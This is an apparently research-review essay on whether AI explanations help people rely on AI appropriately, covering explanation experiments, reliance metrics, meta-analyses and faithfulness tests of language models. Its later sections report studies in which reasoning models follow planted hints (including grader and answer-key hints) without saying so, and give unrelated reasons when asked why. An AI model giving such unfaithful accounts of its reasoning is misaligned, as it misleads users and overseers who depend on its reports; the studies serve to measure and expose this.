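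This doesn't overturn the kitchen result, because people in the face experiments had to examine every box, while the students chose how many videos to watch. A good first impression may be harmful mainly because it leads people to stop checking. If so, an analyst who can choose which alerts to inspect is more at risk than one who has to review them all. Nourani and colleagues suggest starting users with guided training that mostly shows a system's strengths but includes some errors and explains them.

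### Cars that take advice

Berkeley's driving system gives reasons and accepts instructions. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) presents an early version in which a passenger could tell the car that pedestrians were in the crosswalk, but someone had to give the advice at the right moment. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns general rules in training, such as slowing down when the road is wet, and determines when they apply.

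The newer system first describes the scene in words ("the road is wet"). It turns this into a command ("slow down"), and a controller then sets the car's path and speed to match. The sentences therefore affect how the car drives, whereas many systems only write an explanation after the decision. A user who reads "the road is dry" in heavy rain has found a fault that could affect the driving, and has some idea of what advice would correct it.

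The paper's *Supplemental Material* (2020) describes a small test in which 20 people recruited online watched a simulated car. Ten saw only how it drove, while the other ten also saw highlighted regions and written reasons, before and after the car received advice. Everyone explained why the system had failed, and rated their confidence in that answer and their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a system that takes advice can increase trust, and Turek cites their work for the programme's lesson about advice and trust. The study is weak evidence for this because the same ten people rated the car before and after the advice, always in that order. The advice in the simulated scenarios also gave the car the fact it needed, such as "the light is red". If the car then stopped, people had good reason to trust it more, but they might have felt the same about a car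 that an engineer had repaired without telling them.

Researchers would also have to give the car bad advice to find out whether trust becomes more appropriate. A car that drives through a red light because a passenger says it is green deserves less trust than one that ignores the passenger.

Other evidence suggests that letting users give a model feedback doesn't always raise their trust in it. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Donald Honeycutt, Mahsan Nourani and Eric Ragan in which people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate. In their own second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues told participants that user feedback had updated the AI between two sessions. Its accuracy then rose from 40% to 60% for one group and fell from 80% to 60% for another. At the end, both groups rated the AI about the same (3.38 and 3.34 out of 7). Advice may raise trust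 when people see it fix a specific failure immediately, as in Berkeley's simulator, but not when they spend a session finding one error after another.

### Do the results support DARPA's claims?

Three of the four main experiments measured what people did as well as what they thought. The Berkeley experiment relied on ratings and a written diagnosis, so it can't show whether advice helps people use the car better.

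| Experiment | Ratings | Behaviour | Did explanations help when the AI was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers (Yang and colleagues) | Preferred examples | Predicting the AI's label | Maps did, chosen examples didn't |
| SRI (Ray and colleagues) | Helpfulness | Games won | Probably, if some explanations were accurate |
| Texas at Dallas (Nourani and colleagues) | Confidence, helpfulness | Judging rules, predicting matches | No clear sign |
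| Berkeley (Kim and colleagues) | Trust, confidence | None | Not tested |

The claim that explanations help most when the AI is wrong therefore holds for only some explanations. The strongest support came from SRI's game, where players saw how the AI interpreted every image and could ask another question if something looked odd. The kitchen tool also showed what the system had detected, but many of the system's mistakes were in videos that people had little reason to open.

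DARPA's other claim was that a task must be hard enough for explanations to help. SRI's results fit this. Without explanations, players won mainly when the images were easy to tell apart, while with explanations, the games they won were about as hard as the ones they lost. But difficulty isn't enough, because explanations didn't help the students in the kitchen experiment, even though they had plenty of room to improve their predictions.

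The Rutgers results suggest that a task can also be too hard for some explanations. Chosen examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as similar breeds of terrier, when the classifier was right. Saliency maps were better at exposing mistakes in familiar categories. An analyst who has never seen a type of vehicle would have no expectation to compare with the map.

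## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

On average, people make only slightly better decisions when AI advice comes with an explanation than when the same advice comes without one. Explanations clearly helped in some experiments and made decisions worse in others. Counting correct decisions also can't show whether people got better at spotting wrong advice or just accepted more advice, right or wrong.

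### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, as when an analyst acts on a classifier's false alert. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice, as when the analyst dismisses a true alert. Many studies count how often people do each.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that these counts don't show whether the classifier influenced the analyst's decision. An analyst who spotted the trucks before the alert appeared would have acted anyway, so accepting the alert isn't evidence of relying on the classifier. And when an analyst accepts a false alert, the classifier may have misled them, or they may have made the same mistake independently.

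Their solution is to have people decide twice, before and after they see the advice. They leave out every case in which the person's first decision matched the advice, and compute two ratios from the rest. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people who start wrong switch to correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often people who start right resist wrong advice. In the form that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses, they are

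$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{starts wrong, AI right, ends right}}{\text{starts wrong, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{starts right, AI wrong, ends right}}{\text{starts right, AI wrong}}.$$

Suppose that analysts disagree with the truck classifier in 30 cases. The classifier is right in 20 of them and the analysts are right in the other 10. Here are invented results with and without an explanation:

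| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to correct advice (RAIR) | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 16 of 20 (0.80) |
| Resist wrong advice (RSR) | 7 of 10 (0.70) | 3 of 10 (0.30) |
| Follow the classifier | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Decide correctly | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With the explanation, analysts rely on the advice much more but make the same number of correct decisions, because they gain four correct decisions and lose four others. Measuring only accuracy would suggest that the explanation had no effect, while measuring only how often analysts followed the advice might make it look like a success.

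How these changes affect accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If $n_1$ is the number of cases in which only the AI starts out right and $n_2$ the number in which only the person does, the change in correct decisions is

$$n_1 \times (\text{change in RAIR}) + n_2 \times (\text{change in RSR}).$$

In the example this is 20 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.4 = 0. With a worse classifier, the analysts might be right in 20 of the disagreements and the classifier in 10. The same explanation would then lead them to make six fewer correct decisions. An explanation that raises accuracy in an experiment can therefore lower it at work if the AI there makes more mistakes.

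This trade-off also happens in real experiments. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only feature attributions, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects was uncertain, and the drop in resistance to wrong advice (RSR) was somewhere between 1% and 25%.

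Researchers have quickly adopted the two ratios. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR, but more of them, 13, counted over-reliance separately.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice probably makes them think harder about the case, and designers sometimes add this step on purpose to reduce over-reliance. In practice, an analyst usually sees the alert first. Experiments that ask for an initial decision may therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong advice at work.

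Researchers also disagree about what "appropriate" reliance requires. Schemmer and colleagues want people to judge each piece of advice on its merits. They also describe an older view from automation research, that if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, the person should always follow the machine. Which view fits depends on whether people can recognize the machine's errors. If the classifier fails mostly on bare ground, an analyst can learn to spot the bad alerts. If its errors have no visible pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the analyst or the classifier.

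People can do much worse than they would by accepting all of the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on used-car prices, even the most accurate group would have done better that way. Across all groups, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%.

### Better than what?

Claims that explanations improve decisions can rest on three different comparisons:

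- **The person alone.** If people do better with explained advice than without help, then the advice and the explanation together are useful. The advice may deserve all the credit.
- **The person with unexplained advice.** This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.
- **The AI alone.** If the AI does better by itself than with a person making the final decision, the person is reducing accuracy, however much the explanation helps them.

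Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it *augmentation* when a person with AI beats the person alone, and *synergy* when the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews that showed augmentation but not synergy, with people right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers who ran that experiment found both when they used photographs of birds, where people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

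The AI alone is the right baseline only for tasks that don't need a person to decide. The law may require a person, or a mistake may be so serious that someone has to be accountable for it, as when an analyst's report leads to a military strike. For such tasks, augmentation matters more than synergy. For most others, there should be a good reason to use a human-AI team that does worse than the AI alone.

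### The effect of adding an explanation

The best estimate of what explanations add comes from Haag, who analysed 33 studies from 27 articles. He expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Explained advice compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
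| Unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, explained advice would raise accuracy by about 8 points over no help, but by only about 1.4 points over unexplained advice.

Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, researchers don't explain how they assigned people to groups or if they exclude many participants afterwards. The average effect compared with unexplained advice was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 where there were some concerns and 0.28 where the risk was high. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer statistically significant. The benefit compared with no help didn't follow this pattern and, if anything, was larger in studies with a lower risk of bias.

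Some explanations may still be useful, because a true average effect of 0.07 could consist of a few that help a lot and many that do nothing. Haag found moderate variation between results, most of it from five unusual ones. Removing them hardly changed the average (0.10), so they don't account for the small benefit.

Haag found that the kinds of explanation don't differ significantly, but the effect of each kind is still very uncertain. Compared with unexplained advice, the effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of feature attribution differed clearly from zero. The interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could still be moderately helpful or harmful.

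The result is also limited in scope, because Haag included only decisions that can be marked right or wrong and that people made while the explanation was on the screen. This excludes price estimates and experiments like the pension one, in which people learned from explanations and then decided without help. Explanations may be more useful for teaching people than for advising them on a decision.

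The finding has been stable so far. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) analyzed only nine articles and found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. An analysis of three times as many articles found a barely detectable benefit.

### Do people improve on the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Most of the experiments were about decisions, where the combination did worse by 0.27. In tasks such as writing or making images, it did better by 0.19, though this could be due to chance.

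Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered most. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The bird and hotel review tasks fit this explanation. People could see when the AI had misidentified a bird, but they had little idea what a fake review looks like, so they overrode the AI in the wrong cases.

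These experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. As systems improve, AI alone will outperform people alone on more tasks. On those tasks, the typical set-up, in which the person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, is less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the work instead, so that the AI handles the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments had tried this, too few to show whether it works.

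Explanations made no significant difference to synergy. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because it comes mostly from comparing experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and those experiments differ in many other ways.

### Does outcome feedback change the picture?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, thought the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, people had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback*, meaning they weren't told the right answer after each case. The researchers checked the 74 papers in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded which ones included feedback.

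| Experiments with explanations | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This big difference has a plausible cause. An analyst who sees bare ground highlighted in an alert can't know at first whether that is a bad sign. After seeing the outcomes of 50 alerts, the analyst may have noticed that such alerts are usually false, and can then use the explanations to sort alerts. This also fits Berger and colleagues' finding of no evidence that feedback mattered when people had no explanations, because they then have less to connect the outcomes with.

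But the evidence is limited. The interval with feedback includes zero, so explanations and feedback together may produce no synergy. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so those 10 may differ from the others in ways that matter more than feedback. For example, they may have tended to use tasks that people do better than the AI, which alone could produce positive synergy. Only three of the 10 examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session, which could show whether people were learning.

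The idea should be tested directly by giving some people explanations, some feedback, some both and some neither. If it is right, it would be a problem for many real uses, where feedback comes late or never. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people they turned down would have repaid. An analyst may never find out what was in the trucks. Such users might need to train first on old cases with known answers.

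### Separating the advice from its explanation

Several experiments from 2026 measure the effect of the explanation separately from that of the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this within single decisions. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a written reason.

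| Stage | Correct | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without further improving their accuracy. The design may slightly understate the benefit of explanations, because students had already committed to an answer twice and may have been reluctant to change it again.

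A second experiment avoids that problem. One hundred students each solved ten puzzles once, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI advice. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students working alone got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI advice got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. With 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from these additions, but it clearly shows that most of the improvement came from the advice.

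The probabilities may have been more useful for deciding when to rely on the AI. Using answers people had already given, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had counted whenever it clearly favoured one option and the student's answer had counted otherwise. The AI alone was 60% accurate. This approach needs a fresh test, but it is the sort of division of labour that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

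The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI that was again right on six of the ten.

| Help | Agreed with right advice | Found the answer despite wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Plus its probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
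| Plus an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Plus the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations raised both rates, so they did more than make people agree. They were also the only kind of help that raised people's accuracy above the AI's own 60%. This is one of the clearest cases of an explanation improving decisions, but the evidence comes from 20 people per group and ten questions, and even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. The study didn't record what students would have answered alone, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from the table, and some of the students who agreed with right advice would have given the same answer without it.

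The used-car experiment shows the more common pattern. Among its 240 participants, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points. If the AI had been right 25% of the time instead of 75%, the same shift in behaviour would probably have lowered accuracy slightly.

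### Why do explanations change reliance?

Researchers have three main accounts. One is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever it contains. Another is that checking an explanation takes effort, and people often decide that it isn't worth it. The third is that an explanation helps only if it makes mistakes easier to verify. The accounts are compatible, and a simple model shows how they fit together. A sensible person checks the advice if

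$$p \times q \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is how likely they think it is that the advice is wrong, $q$ is the chance that checking would reveal a mistake, $L$ is the loss from an undetected mistake and $c$ is the cost of checking.

Suppose a false alert wastes an hour of an analyst's time and checking one takes five minutes. If the analyst thinks that 20% of alerts are false and that a check would catch half of those, checking saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, slightly more than it takes. If an explanation that looks expert then lowers the analyst's estimate of false alerts to 10%, checking would save only three minutes, so the analyst stops. But if the explanation also pointed to the right place in the image, so that a check took two minutes and caught 90% of false alerts, checking would save 5.4 minutes and the analyst would continue. Explanations can therefore increase or reduce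 scrutiny, depending on which of these quantities they change most.

#### A signal of competence

One reason to believe this account is that the placebic explanations satisfied people as much as useful ones. The used-car experiment provides another. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. Showing that the two assessments agreed raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also reduced rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People took agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that it did not indicate accuracy. Showing that the assessments disagreed had no effect.

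Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to identify the mechanism. Two hundred people judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, before and after seeing advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be right half the time. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had counted toward the advice. People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. People with higher levels of either attitude more often abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice. Among people with the same levels of trust and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. Overall, however, people who found the AI more transparent made it slightly more often.

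This suggests, but doesn't show, that the explanations caused the mistakes. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The researchers also randomly assigned only the explanations, not people's sense of transparency or trust. Someone inclined to trust machines may rate an AI as transparent and competent and also follow it too readily, with or without an explanation.

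#### The effort of checking

Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the benefit of thinking against the effort it takes. They over-rely on AI less when a mistake would be embarrassing, as in an email to their boss, than when little depends on it, as in judging the mood of a tweet. This may be a problem for experiments, because online workers who earn a few pounds for judging car prices have little reason to study an explanation. They might study it more closely if they were buying the car.

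The format of an explanation also affects how demanding it is to read. Haag describes a 2023 study by Herm that used a medical image task. People found explanations of why the AI had chosen a label less demanding than explanations of how the AI works or what would have changed the label. They also performed better with the easier explanations.

If effort is the obstacle, one remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves, for example by hiding the AI's advice until they have given an answer. This reduces over-reliance, but according to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), it also increases under-reliance. People who think harder become more willing to reject the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong, because effort alone doesn't give them a way to tell which it is.

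#### Making mistakes easier to verify

An explanation that lets people check the AI's answer would supply that missing information. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* draws on work by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people confirm or reject the answer. The written explanations in the used-car experiment described how the AI reached its conclusion but gave people no new evidence about the car. If the AI said that the mileage justified the price, a buyer who didn't know what such cars sell for had no way to check the claim.

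The difference between the puzzles and the LSAT questions fits this account. In a logic question, all the information is on the page, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text and spot a wrong one. A paragraph about rotating shapes is harder to check against a picture. Cohen and colleagues make the related suggestion that words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. They also warn that the experiments used different AI models and explanations, so the kind of task may not explain the difference in results.

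Verification can't fully explain the LSAT result, though, because the expert's explanations were also arguments about a text, and they helped much less than the AI's. The AI's may have been clearer or more detailed, and students did rate them higher for clarity. But some experiments with language models have found that clear writing also makes wrong answers more persuasive.

The accounts also lead to different predictions about which information people will use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could consult both the AI's explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who said they would rely on the AI more tended to use the explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less. We would expect this if explanations mostly reassure people and evidence lets them check. It is unclear which caused which, because people who already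 distrusted the AI had more reason to look at the evidence.

SRI's guessing game is the best example of verification among the DARPA experiments, because players could check the AI's answers against the images. They also got feedback, because they learned at the end of each game whether they had won. An analyst could check advice in a similar way using a display that shows the highlighted region at full resolution beside an earlier photograph of the same place. This would help only if the analyst can recognise a loaded truck, because even a good display doesn't let people verify advice if they know too little to judge the evidence.

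## How are explanations written by language models tested?

A saliency map comes from a separate calculation on a classifier, whereas a language model can write reasons for its own answers. It writes them as it writes everything else, by predicting which words should come next. Its training text contains good arguments for almost every kind of conclusion, so it can usually produce a sensible case for whatever it answered. These reasons are not necessarily the ones that led to the answer.

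Researchers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and uses "faithfulness" as another word for fidelity. Suppose an analyst asks a language model what some trucks are carrying, and gives it a report about them and a note in which a colleague guesses weapons. The model answers "weapons" and explains that the trucks arrived at night under guard. This explanation is plausible, but if the model would have answered "food" without the note, the explanation isn't faithful, because it doesn't mention the note that decided the answer. The analyst may then believe that the model reached the same conclusion as the colleague independently, when its answer depended on the colleague's guess.

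### Adding a hint

Researchers can test for this by adding the note themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. All were reasoning models, meaning that they write out a long *chain of thought* before they answer. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
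3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switched to C.
4. Another language model judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

The models switched in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a written hint. Their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate varied widely between hints.

| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Acknowledged |
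|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% |
| The data attached to the question marks it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The rate also ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained little of the difference.

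A user who reads only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint than one who reads the chain of thought. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

These percentages depend on the method used to judge the chains of thought. A second method, which accepted any chain containing a phrase such as "the professor believes", put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because many chains mentioned the professor and then gave other grounds for the answer. One model ranked seventh by the first method and first by the second, and no people labelled the cases to settle which method was right. The results are good evidence that models often leave out what influenced their answers, but they don't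 reliably identify which model does so least.

A user who doubts a model's answer can also ask the model to explain it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how much this reveals. They asked three models for lists that almost always included a particular name, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they edited the chain of thought to include a reason for omitting that name, as if the model had written it. For Einstein, the reason was either mild (pseudoscientific groups have exploited his name) or extreme (he was human, and the model hates humans). Across 50 such lists, the expected name then appeared only 7–44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason. Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned that name.

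| Model | Gave the mild reason | Gave the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise, the models typically gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a diverse range of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every list, including those that still named Einstein. The set-up is also artificial because a person wrote the decisive thought. But two of the three models usually failed to give even the mild reason, so a model's answer to "why?" is weak evidence on its own.

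### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An answer depends on a vast number of small calculations, and any written explanation has to leave most of them out. The explanation about the trucks may be true but incomplete if the model needed both the night-time arrival and the colleague's note to answer "weapons".

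They tested this on three small models, for which the hint test had flagged at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. They replaced each flagged chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had affected it. This happened with more than 20% of flagged chains in many settings, and with 60% in one. They also had the models explain the same answer many times, and estimated how often at least one explanation would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, the estimate for the professor hint was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. More attempts barely raised the estimate for hints in the question's data or in visual marks.

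The first result supports the objection, because a chain of thought that affects the answer is more than decoration. The second is weaker than it looks. If a model mentions the hint in just 13% of its explanations, the chance that 16 independent attempts include at least one mention is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

An analyst reads only one explanation rather than sixteen, and an explanation that leaves out what decided the answer is little better in practice than a false one. Hint tests therefore measure something users need to know, although a low score doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is false.

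Hint tests also only work when the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less often with newer models, which leaves fewer cases to study. They prefer to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do.

### Predicting answers to related questions

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the idea to free text:

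1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation should bear on.
3. A person reads the explanation and decides which answer it implies to each related question, or that it doesn't imply any.
4. The model answers the related questions.
5. The researchers compare the person's predictions with the model's answers.

People have to follow the explanation even if they know it is false, and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Two measures come out of this. *Precision* is the share of predictions that match the model's answers, leaving out questions for which the explanation implies nothing. *Generality* is how varied the remaining questions are:

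$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of questions}.$$

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly.

| Related question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Could an ostrich escape a lion by air? | Yes | No |
| Can bats fly? | None | Yes |

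The question about bats doesn't count because bats aren't birds. One of the other three predictions is right, so precision is 1/3. A simple way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of important words they share by the total number of distinct important words in the pair. The first two questions share "fly" out of "sparrows", "penguins" and "fly", so their similarity is 1/3. The other two pairs share nothing, so the average similarity is 1/9 and generality is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. This explanation applies widely but gives a mostly wrong picture of the model. An explanation that covered only sparrows could have perfect precision but be nearly useless.

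Chen and colleagues found an average precision of about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. Chains of thought were not clearly more precise than explanations written after the answer, even though the model generates its answer from the chain. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation. Disagreement about plausibility doesn't fully explain this, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve precision.

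The method is harder to apply to open-ended tasks such as summarising, where many outputs could fit the same explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as right if the model's output falls within the range that the explanation led the reader to expect. This extension is sensible, but scoring is difficult because nobody can list everything in that range.

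Precision also doesn't show how well people would predict the model without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues added this comparison and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

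$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 30%, because it gains 6 of the 20 possible percentage points. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information about its behaviour.

However, much of that information may not be self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer, the scores fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop suggests that models have some special access to their own reasons, but most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model could give for the answer.

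Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose which pedestrians a car should hit. It kept the car on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the pedestrians' genders were swapped, it swerved. Explanations were least useful on such moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6%, and most useful on questions about diabetes, with 43%.

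### Do people predict better?

The latest results from human participants are much less encouraging. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their confidence much more than their accuracy. The gain in accuracy was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

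The effect of explanations varied with the kind of related question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% on questions that added background facts and fell from 56% to 54% on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, people were right 40% of the time even with an explanation, which is worse than guessing.

The volunteers' written comments suggest why. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also answered the new question. One explanation mentioned that US schools give free lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer inferred that only some students are guaranteed lunch. At other times, a convincing detail led volunteers to abandon a correct first guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded from this that the model would call police work dangerous.

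Models newer than GPT-4 may explain themselves better, but so far the evidence that they do comes mainly from other language models' predictions.

### Do persuasive explanations change decisions?

Someone who uses a language model's advice usually has to decide whether to follow it, and good writing could affect that decision whatever the explanation contains. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this on 320 people. Half judged whether students would pass a class, and half whether people earned more than a certain income. Each person made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and the groups differed in what came with it:

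- no explanation
- a neutral explanation
- a somewhat persuasive explanation
- an extremely persuasive explanation, which often used exaggerated or manipulative language

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but reliance did. Neutral explanations increased reliance most clearly, and somewhat persuasive ones had a similar but less certain effect. Reliance fell back with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

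People who saw no explanation followed the AI noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations narrowed this gap, because much of the extra reliance came when the AI was wrong. This would explain why accuracy didn't rise with reliance, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so the result needs to be tested in a new study. In another unplanned comparison, about 30% of the people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

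A developer therefore can't prevent over-reliance just by making the tone more neutral. Changing what the explanation argues for may work better. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors and laypeople how much they trusted an AI after each of 30 decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers then tried adjusting the explanations. When trust was high, they showed people reasons the AI might be wrong, and when trust was low, they showed reasons in its favour. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

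Most of these experiments used a simulated assistant and had 20 or 30 people per group, though the researchers report that the findings carried over to a real language model. A harder problem is that ordinary users don't report their trust after every decision, and the researchers couldn't infer it accurately from behaviour.

### Explaining uncertainty and training

A language model can also explain why it is unsure. In fact-checking, for example, two sources may contradict each other, and a user who knows this can decide which to believe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a method for writing such explanations. They could be checked in a similar way to the hint test. If the explanation attributes the uncertainty to two conflicting sources, removing one of them should make the model more certain.

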